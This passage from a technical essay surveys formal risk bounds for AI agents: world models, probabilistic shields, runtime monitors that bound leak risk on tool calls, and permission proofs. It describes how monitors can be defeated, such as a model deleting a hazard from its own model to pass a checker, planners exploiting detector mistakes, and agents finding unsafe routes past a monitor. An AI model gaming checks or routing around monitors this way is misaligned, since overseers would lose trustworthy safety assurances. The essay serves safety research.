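of the true probabilities for all pairs at once, with confidence 1 − α. For the 5,209 states of the platelet chain, an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 18 million samples per state, or 94 billion in total. An error of one in a million would take 100 million times as many. This is possible only in a simulator, since nobody can put a hospital into the same state 18 million times.

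Letting the agent explore avoids setting up each state, but it takes a lot of data. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the data needed to find a nearly optimal policy grow with the number of state-action pairs and the cube of the run's length, so a run ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much data.

Knowledge of how the system works can replace most of these samples. In the blood bank, daily demand is the main source of randomness, so the same demand records can serve every state. The rest is bookkeeping that anyone can check. How far a world model can be trusted therefore depends a lot on where it comes from:

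| Source | What people can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Every equation, and predictions against measurements | That nothing important is missing |
| Discrete models learned from data | The average error under one policy | That the agent will stay in similar situations |
| Programs written by language models | Every line, and predictions against data | That the auditors notice errors and omissions |
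| Large neural simulators | Predictions against what happened | The network's predictions everywhere else |

### Models that engineers write

Engineers have built models by hand for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars, epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach probably gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where they stop applying.

Their plan for a self-driving car uses that understanding. The world model is a set of scenarios, each with its own description of the road, the weather, the time of day and the other drivers. A monitor checks whether the car is still in one of these scenarios, and a backup system takes over if it isn't. The backup has to meet a smaller set of safety rules, and its own world model makes weaker assumptions. Engineers don't have to foresee everything with this design, but the monitor has to detect when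 the car has left the scenarios they did foresee.

The authors concede that hand-built models may not be accurate enough for AI that deals directly with users, the economy or ecosystems. For such systems, they propose using AI to build the model.

### Learned models with a bound on the gap to reality

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, showed how to learn a small discrete model of an unknown environment and bound the gap between the two. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, made the training up to ten times faster. The newer method works like this:

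1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning.
2. Train an encoder that turns each real state into a short string of bits. Nine bits give 512 possible states. Some bits are reserved for labels such as "unsafe", so the encoder can't merge a safe state with an unsafe one.
3. Learn the probabilities of moving between these strings, along with a simplified policy that sees only the bits.
4. Run the simplified policy in the real environment and measure the transition loss, which is the average distance between the model's prediction for the next state and the truth.
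5. Compute the probability of failure in the small model.

The guarantee covers only the simplified policy, so that is the one to deploy. In the experiments, it performed about as well as the original policy.

The probabilities are discounted, which means that a failure after t steps counts as γᵗ of a failure. Averaged over the states the policy visits, the gap between the discounted probability in the model and the true one is at most

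γ / (1 − γ) × transition loss

With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this is 99 times the loss. The last column below applies the formula to the published losses:

| Task | Real variables | States in the model | Failure in the model | Transition loss | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | 2 | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 38 |
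| Swing up a two-part arm | 6 | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64 |
| Land a spacecraft | 8 | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Hold a pendulum upright | 3 | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so bounds of 13 to 64 give no information about the real risk. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001, 1,300 times smaller than the lowest loss reported here. The models may be much better than these bounds suggest. In the landing task, the total discounted reward in the model differed from the measured one by only 0.04. But this is evidence from testing, and the bound was meant to give a stronger assurance than testing does.

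*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions with measured results more directly. The researchers trained policies to cross single rooms while avoiding moving adversaries, then had a planner combine them to cross a whole building. In a building with nine rooms, where the agent could survive two hits, the model predicted a discounted success probability of 0.43, but the researchers measured 0.01. The model was too optimistic in all five buildings, by a factor of 1.8 in the best case and about 760 in the worst, although the paper's introduction describes the predictions as close to the observed values. Much of the error may be about how long the agent takes, because it reached its goal in 70% of the nine-room runs, and discounting heavily penalises slow runs. Even so, a safety case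 can't rely on a model that overestimates success.

The study also found a problem with combining verified parts. The researchers measured each room's loss with the agent and the adversaries starting in particular positions. In the full building, the starting positions depend on what happened in the previous rooms, and in the worst case the measured loss has no relation to the loss in the building. A theorem does connect the two, but it can multiply the measured loss by an enormous factor. If some starting position is twice as likely in the building as it was in training, and a room has only 400 states, the factor is 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰.

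A theorem in *Deep SPI* extends the error bound to a policy that has changed since the data were collected, if no action's probability has grown by a factor of 1/γ or more. With γ = 0.99, the limit is a relative increase of about 1%, so an action that the old policy chose 30% of the time could rise to about 30.3%. The bound doubles when the largest increase is about half a percent, and goes to infinity as that increase approaches the limit. If the old policy never took an action in some state, the new policy can't take it there either. The theorem therefore supports many small, carefully measured updates, but gives no guarantee for an agent that does something new.

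The researchers also built a training algorithm on this idea and tested it on 57 Atari games. It scored at least as well as standard methods, and its world model predicted transitions more accurately than an earlier method's did, but the experiments did not produce safety bounds. In his 2026 paper, Delgrange calls current error estimates conservative and often static, and proposes updating them as the agent collects data. The verifier would then mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough experience of it. This seems right, although somebody still has to gather that experience safely.

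### Programs and simulators that AI produces

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, contrasts world models that a language model writes as programs with those stored in a neural network's weights. Programs are easy to inspect and rerun, but each environment requires a separate program. Weights can capture an environment in great detail but are hard to verify.

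So far these programs have worked best where the rules are known and chance plays little part, as in many games. Of the earlier systems that *CASSANDRA* (2026) reviews, one assumed that nothing in the environment was random. Two others learned probabilities, but only over a limited set of code fragments, and nobody had tested them in complex random environments. The probabilities matter most for a safety bound, and a language model's general knowledge of how forklifts work does not include how often one comes down a particular corridor.

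Delgrange proposes a loop for modelling unfamiliar environments. A language model uses a few observations to write a program in PRISM's language, Storm checks the program against the specification, and the language model revises it if Storm finds a counterexample. In the warehouse, the loop would produce a new model after a corridor is blocked. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that checking may become a bottleneck, and that errors may grow as the model and the specification drift.

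Using the check as a training reward, which Delgrange suggests as an option, creates a further danger. If Storm finds a possible collision with a forklift, the language model can remove the counterexample either by planning a safer route or by deleting the forklift from the program. Training would also have to score the program's predictions against new observations, so that deleting a real hazard lowers the total reward.

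People still do part of the modelling. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) found seven articles on generating models for model checking. In one, the researchers corrected the models by hand before checking them. In another, the language model wrote both the model and the property to be checked. If the language model gets the system wrong, the same mistake can end up in both, and the check will pass.

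Large neural simulators, which predict the next image or observation directly, can cover far more situations than anyone could program. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, lists four scores for judging their predictions: how ordinary a sequence of events looks to a video model, how far the prediction was from what happened, how much several models disagree, and whether failure is still avoidable. These scores are useful warnings, but models trained on the same data can all make the same error, and their predictions will then agree despite being wrong. A certificate found inside such a simulator carries over to the real system if the simulated dynamics match the real ones closely enough, and establishing this again requires a bound on the model's error.

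Some systems combine the two. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of a visual world in a program, and a video model turns that state into images. People can inspect the rules, but an agent that acts on the images also relies on the video model.

### People as nondeterminism

Wherever the model comes from, it usually has to include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues would treat their behaviour as nondeterministic. Allowing more behaviours makes the model more likely to cover what people actually do, but it also weakens the bound. In the earlier example, including a bystander who might step forward raised the bound to 0.041.

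A person who makes no single attempt more dangerous can do much worse. Suppose a bystander may block the way to the goal, so that the careful action still crashes with probability 0.01 but otherwise always sends the agent back to A. If the bystander does this every time, the agent keeps trying until it crashes:

b = 0.01 + 0.99b, so b = 1

Limiting the number of attempts would help, but with 20 attempts the worst-case risk would still be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, which is nine times the permitted risk.

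If the model allows every possible human response, the worst-case probability of harm is close to 1 almost as soon as an agent gives advice, because a person could respond to nearly any useful answer in a way that causes harm. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot may state the correct dose of a painkiller, and a customer may still swallow the whole packet. Only an agent that never answers would pass verification under such a model.

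The modeller therefore has to exclude some behaviour. If the bystander from the earlier example is assumed to step forward on at most 10% of attempts, the bound falls from 0.041 to 0.017 and the careful policy passes. It still passes with a limit of up to about 21%. But any such limit is an empirical claim about people, who may change their behaviour once they get used to the robot.

Physical limits are more dependable than predictions of behaviour. No pedestrian runs faster than 13 metres per second, so a car can keep enough distance without anyone predicting where the pedestrian will go. There is no similar limit on what a user may type or believe, so modelling behaviour as nondeterministic is much more useful for robots than for chatbots.

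### From "out of fuel" to "harmful advice"

A PCTL formula can mention harm only through labels on states. For "out of fuel", the program looks at one variable and checks whether it is zero. Some rules for language-model agents are almost as simple. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests that the probability of accessing data without prior authentication should be below 0.01, which in PCTL is

P<0.01 [ (not authenticated) U access ]

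The computer already records logins and data access, so it can supply both labels.

Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, not only on the text. Taking ibuprofen is reasonable advice for most people with a headache but dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. To label the state correctly, the world model must include the ulcer, whether the person takes the pill, and what happens over the following days. A vague label such as "harmful advice" therefore also makes the world model larger. In borderline cases people disagree about what counts as harm, so even a perfect prediction of the consequences would not determine the label.

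The usual solution is a proxy, a simpler rule that stands in for harm. A medical adviser might be forbidden to recommend more than the maximum dose on the packet. A program can check this rule, which would prevent many injuries in ordinary conversations. But it would not protect a person with an ulcer, who could be harmed by a dose below the maximum.

Proxies become less reliable when a capable system searches for the best plan that satisfies them. Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 99 of those. If the agent picks at random from the remaining 9,901 plans, it does harm about once in 10,000 choices. But harmful plans often score well because they cut corners. If the harmful plan that the detector missed has the highest score, an agent that picks the best-scoring plan will choose it every time, even though the detector is as accurate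 as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer. They require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so it gains nothing by going further. This removes one incentive to fool the detector. An agent told to minimise detected harm would keep looking for ways to fool it, while an agent that only has to stay below a limit can stop. But the agent in the example was never rewarded for fooling the detector. It did so because it was searching for the highest-scoring plan that passed.

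They also discuss conservative rules, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. One is that the AI must have no incentive to influence the outside world. A system that only proves theorems might satisfy this rule, but an agent used to order supplies or answer customers could not do its job while following it.

Another option is to learn the label from examples of human judgement and use the trained network in the formula. This covers cases that nobody could write down, but the proof then applies only to what the network labels as harmful, and a planner can exploit the network's mistakes, as with any proxy. More data may not fix this, because most kinds of data used to infer people's preferences fit several different reward functions, even in unlimited quantities.

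One proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, deliberately leaves the AI uncertain about a person's preferences. The AI shares the person's goal but doesn't know what it is, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. But proving that such an AI benefits the person requires a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

Rules for the whole system, such as a ban on collisions, work better when harm is physical. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked rulebook for cars, in which avoiding injury can take priority over staying in the lane. An AI medical adviser, however, has no sensors in the patient's body, where the harm happens.

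How easily a specification can be formalised depends on the domain, as their examples show. For a program that translates code between programming languages, the specification is that the new code does the same as the old and lacks certain kinds of security flaws. For a medical agent, the specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is "a model of the human body". The medical specification describes what people want, but a verifier could not use it in that form. They reply that most approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what an AI should do. That is fair, but a numerical guarantee is a stronger claim than most other approaches make, and an error in the specification invalidates it.

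### What a convincing demonstration would look like

Water treatment would be a good domain, and Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the candidates. Water that flows into a tank must either flow out or raise the level. Overflows and wrong chlorine levels are easy to measure. People affect the plant mainly through their demand for water, and the size of the pipes limits that demand. A neural controller could run the plant with a monitor and a backup controller, as in Ammann's arrangement.

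The team would publish the model, the specification and the bound before the trial, and engineers from outside the project would look for missing hazards. The team should train the controller hard to save energy and chemicals, because a weakly optimised controller wouldn't test the proxies. The trial would then run through storms, pump failures and changes of staff, while a separate group tried to cause failures.

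During the trial, the monitor would compare each observation with the model, a check Ammann also wants. This works best if the model gives ranges rather than probabilities, because a single reading outside the permitted range proves the model wrong, whereas an event the model gives a 1% probability can happen even if the model is right.

Even this plant would need a very accurate model. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. With a model error of one in a million per step, the guarantee for a year is only 0.59. By the 3/N rule, confirming that error rate takes 3 million minutes without a surprise, or almost six years at one plant. To guarantee 0.99 for a year, the error would have to be about 1 in 50 million, which would take 300 years to confirm.

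The backup controller makes the problem manageable. If the monitor notices every model error and the backup handles 99% of them safely, an error rate of one in a million per step leaves a guarantee of about 0.995 for the year. Testing the backup is much quicker because engineers can create surprises on purpose, and 300 trials without a failure are evidence that it fails at most 1% of the time. The trials have to resemble the surprises that actually occur, which is another reason to let outsiders choose them.

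Someone should also use complaints, repair bills and records of illness in the area to count harms without relying on the specification's labels. If the plant met its specification but more people became ill, the proxy failed. Some harm would occur whoever ran the plant, so the fair comparison is with what would have happened without the AI. Similar plants under ordinary control could provide an estimate of that.

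A harder test would use an agent that talks to people but has a narrow job, such as renewing repeat prescriptions. Patients could write anything they liked, but sending the wrong drug, the wrong dose or a combination that a standard database lists as dangerous could each be clearly labelled as a harm. Doctors could review a random sample of cases for harms that the labels missed. If the agent stayed within a useful bound for several years without refusing most requests, even as people tried to mislead it, that would be the first good evidence that this kind of modelling can extend to agents that work in ordinary language.

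## Bounding risk at each action while the agent runs

An agent that renews prescriptions can send the wrong dose only by placing an order. A program that checks each order before it goes out can therefore stop a wrong one, regardless of why the agent placed it. Such a program, called a runtime monitor, avoids most of the difficulties of verifying a policy. It checks the action the agent has proposed, so nobody has to work out what the agent would do in every possible situation.

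The size of the network, the length of the transcript and the randomness of the replies then stop mattering. The monitor needs a model only of what bears on safety, such as the patient's other drugs and the permitted doses, and a way to bound the risk of the proposed action. (ProbGuard also intervenes during a run, but it predicts risk from the agent's past behaviour.)

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a monitor like this is called a shield. The first shields, from the late 2010s, ruled out bad states completely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) explains that checking one action at a time is enough to do this, and that the shield never interferes with a policy that already avoids bad states completely. But in many environments no action is completely safe. In the four-state example, both actions in B can lead to a crash, so such a shield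 would allow neither.

Probabilistic shields, which came next, accept some risk:

1. Build an MDP of the part of the environment that matters for safety.
2. Compute the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve from each state.
3. For each available action, average these values over the possible next states. This gives the risk of taking the action now and being as careful as possible afterwards.
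4. Block any action whose risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by more than a chosen factor, and replace it with a permitted one.

In B, the careful action has a risk of 0.014. Taking the fast action once and the careful action afterwards has a risk of 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.014, or about 0.051, which is 3.6 times as high. A shield with a factor of 2 blocks the fast action, and one with a factor of 5 allows it.

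The second step never queries the network, so it avoids the slowest part of verifying a trained policy. One shield also works for every policy in the same environment. State explosion still limits the size of the model, but the model can leave out anything that affects only the rewards.

### A limit on each action and a limit on the run

The shield with a factor of 5 allows the fast action on every visit to B, so an agent can always go fast and crash with probability 0.053, well above the limit of 0.02. Heck and colleagues point out that shields of this type guarantee nothing about the run as a whole. Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the risks the agent has already taken.

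*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by adding a safety budget to the state. The agent then stays safe throughout training, and the best policy the shield allows is also the best of all safe policies. The method requires a finite MDP and known probabilities for everything that affects safety.

In the four-state example, the budget starts at 0.02. The fast action needs 0.051, so the agent has to be careful on its first visit to B. This uses up 0.01. The other 0.01 only has to cover the 29% of cases in which the agent returns to A, so in those cases the budget becomes

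0.01 / 0.29 ≈ 0.0345

which is still too little for the fast action. After a second careful attempt, the budget is (0.0345 − 0.01)/0.29, or about 0.084, and the agent may go fast from its third visit onwards. Its overall crash probability is then about 0.017, which is within the limit. Few runs get as far as a third visit, so taking more risk there adds little to the total.

A risk budget can still be divided in different ways. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two states the agent enters, and each state offers a harmless action and one that certainly leads to a bad state. If the probability of reaching a bad state is limited to 0.5, a policy may choose the bad action after heads or after tails, but not after both. The shield can't observe in a single run what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no shield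 can guarantee the limit without restricting at least one safe policy.

They also tested some compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken, and in experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. A third kind becomes more permissive as it processes recorded runs and keeps the full guarantee, but it can need a very large number of runs.

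The methods above all assume that the model's probabilities are right. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a set of possible probabilities, which can come from samples, and guarantees safety under the worst of them. With more samples, the set shrinks and the agent's rewards recover. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a critic, a network trained to estimate risk. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theory focuses on environments without randomness.

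Other shields that work without a complete model look only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate whether a whole series of actions will end safely. In navigation tasks in LogiCity, a simulated city, this made training considerably safer without worsening task performance. But the critic's estimate does not provide the bound on risk that a safety claim needs.

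### From driving to sending files

Doing nothing is usually an option for a software agent, and usually a safe one. An unsent email rarely hurts anyone, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. A shield for a car therefore has to look ahead to keep the car out of states where every action is dangerous. A monitor for emails and files can focus on what has already happened, because the risk depends on what a file contains and where its contents came from.

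In June 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind published a method for bounding that risk in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026). A monitor holds each tool call before it takes effect, works out what state the call would produce, and computes an upper bound on the probability that this state violates a policy. If the bound is under a chosen threshold, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor cancels the call and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else.

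In the paper's first example, a user gives an agent unreleased revenue figures and then asks it to use them in a press release. The agent's next action would send both messages to an outside service, which the policy forbids if either contains protected information. A classifier estimates the probability that a message contains protected information at 0.45 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

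A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately lets both through. But one sensitive message is enough to violate the policy. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one is sensitive is

1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59

and if nothing is known about how they are related, it can be as high as

0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70

which happens if the messages are never both sensitive. It can also be as low as 0.45, if the second is sensitive only when the first is. The monitor uses 0.70, so with the same threshold of 0.5 it blocks the call. If a developer knows that the messages tend to be sensitive together, the highest possible value falls to 0.59.

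### Rules for tools

Agents also change files before sending them. The monitor tracks these changes with rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. Under these rules, a copy is sensitive if the original is, a merged file is sensitive if any of its sources is, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed. The starting facts are uncertain, and each has a lower and an upper bound on its probability.

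Suppose that file A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and that the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The agent redacts A, merges the result with B, and wants to send the merged file to a supplier. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, and never when B is. The probability of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If everything were independent, it would be

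0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one under the first calculation and allow it under the second.

Assuming independence can lead to much larger errors. If an agent redacts the same file twice and each attempt has a 0.1 probability of failing, the probability that both fail is 0.01 under independence. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 0.1.

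### The exact calculation and a faster one

A general way to find the worst case is to list every combination of true and false facts and treat the probability of each combination as an unknown. Combinations that violate a rule get probability 0. The other probabilities must add up to 1 and agree with the limits on the starting facts. A solver then finds the probabilities that make a leak most likely. This is a linear program, which solvers handle well, but the number of unknowns doubles with each added fact, from 64 for six facts to about 10¹⁵ for 50.

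Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together, which comes to 1,275 numbers for 50 facts. This is enough to express the rules, because any rule can be split into steps with at most two inputs. The numbers form a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the facts can have a negative average square. Any actual probability distribution meets this condition.

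The simplified calculation, called a relaxation, never underestimates the risk. Any real set of probabilities gives a matrix that passes the test and has the same probability of a leak. The solver searches all the matrices that pass, so the maximum it finds is at least as high as the true one. It can be higher because some matrices pass even though no real probabilities produce them. For example, if three facts are each true half the time, the probability that both facts in a pair are true must average at least 1/6 across the three pairs, but a matrix with an average of 1/8 can also pass the test.

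### What the tests measured

The researchers used 197 sequences of shell commands, to which they added a final step that shares data, and 377 recorded agent runs. They compared the relaxation with Praline, an earlier solver that also allows for correlations, with random sampling that assumes independence, and with separate thresholds for each fact. These are the results when the monitor had to block actions with a risk above 0.5:

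| Method | Violations blocked, shell commands | Justified blocks, shell commands | Violations blocked, agent runs | Justified blocks, agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Independent sampling | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Separate thresholds | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

A "violation" here is an action whose exact worst-case risk is above the threshold, whether or not any data would have leaked. The relaxation never underestimates that risk, so it was guaranteed to block every violation. The more informative result is that, across three thresholds on these two benchmarks, at least 98.3% of the actions it blocked were violations.

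It was also fast enough to use while an agent works. Calculations averaged 0.22 seconds for the shell commands and 0.30 seconds for the agent runs, compared with about 1 and 7 seconds for Praline. But it took 1.9 seconds to Praline's 0.3 on six tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, which have more complicated dependencies.

Independent sampling can also be too strict. When the researchers specified that the input files tended to be sensitive together and lowered the threshold to 0.2, only 61% of the blocks from sampling were justified, compared with 98% of those from the relaxation.

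These tests are good evidence that the calculation is accurate on short runs. They are weaker evidence about protecting real data, because the researchers randomly generated the classifier and redaction probabilities for the two agent benchmarks. The researchers also left out every run with more than 12 starting facts and rules, because the exact calculation for comparison would have taken too long.

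### What the bound depends on

In practice, the probabilities have to be measured. Testers run a tool on examples with known answers and compute an upper limit on its failure rate. With five failures in 200 trials, the limit is about 5% at 95% confidence. With no failures in N trials, it is about 3/N. If a calculation relies on ten such limits, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%, so each needs 99.5% confidence to give 95% overall.

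The measured rates also have to hold for the files the agent handles. A redaction tool tested on typed contracts may fail much more often on scanned letters. If a classifier gives a group of messages a score of 0.45, about 45% of them must be sensitive.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence when the tools fail. This is reasonable if the tools process only trusted input, or if someone has shown they resist manipulation, but the paper does not try to establish either. For an agent that reads email from strangers, this assumption may be harder to justify than the rest of the calculation.

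The rules must also describe the tools correctly. This is easy for a copy command, but agents often write and run their own scripts, and nobody can write rules for those in advance. Finally, the policy has to specify the harm. A bound on leaks of customer data does not cover a fraudulent payment. Harms that are hard to specify in a world model are just as hard to specify for a monitor.

### Permissions without probabilities

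Other tools avoid probabilities by proving what an agent is permitted to do. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for running agents, includes a policy prover that either shows that the modelled permissions stay within an operator's limits or identifies a specific action that exceeds them. According to Raman (2026) in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, OpenShell is adopting the policy language Cedar partly because a program can always determine how two Cedar policies compare. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight, a service from Amazon's cloud business, uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break company rules.

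*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of scripts. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable sandbox, records what the command does, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them. The researchers can prove that a policy maintains a safety rule over runs of any length. On two benchmarks, the monitor blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The proofs rely on a program that translates recorded system calls into actions, which the researchers tested but did not prove correct. Someone also has to label each kind of file in advance, and it isn't obvious how to label a file that is sensitive with probability 0.45.

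### Adding up risk over a long run

If every permitted action preserves a rule, the rule holds for the whole run, however long it is. Probabilities add up instead. With n actions that each have a risk of at most r, the probability that at least one does harm is at most n × r. For a risk of 1 in 1,000 per action, the totals are:

| Actions | All failures coincide | Failures are independent | Worst case |
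|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.632 | 1 |

Allowing for any correlation between failures adds little to the bound as long as the total risk is small. At 100 actions, it raises the bound only from 0.095 to 0.100. The number of actions matters much more, unless someone can show that the failures mostly coincide.

A threshold on each transfer therefore doesn't cap the risk of the whole run at the same level. Two transfers with a risk of 0.49 each would both pass a threshold of 0.5, but the probability that at least one leaks something could be 0.98. The monitor can account for this by bounding the probability that any file sent so far was sensitive, which treats all the transfers as one merged file. The bound then rises with each uncertain transfer. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that in long runs with a lot of merging,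 the bound can approach 1 even if the starting probabilities are tiny. The monitor could then require a person to approve each action, but the researchers warn that people get tired of such requests.

The total is more useful when fewer actions can do harm. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands and the limit for the whole run is 1%. If any of the commands could leak data, each can have a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, and showing that a tool is this reliable takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If a permission proof establishes that only five of the commands can send anything out, each of those can have a risk of 1 in 500, which takes about 1,500 trials without a failure to show. Permission proofs therefore complement probability bounds by reducing the number of actions that use up the risk budget.

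Testing the agent itself would need only 300 clean runs to establish the same limit, but developers would have to repeat them after every update. A tool's failure rate stays valid for a new agent that handles the same kinds of files, and testing a tool on a document is usually much quicker than running an agent for an hour.

A strict budget may also stop the agent from finishing its work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and its monitor did not compute probability bounds. But the DeepMind tests counted justified blocks rather than finished tasks, so they don't measure how much an agent could get done under a strict budget for the whole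 run.
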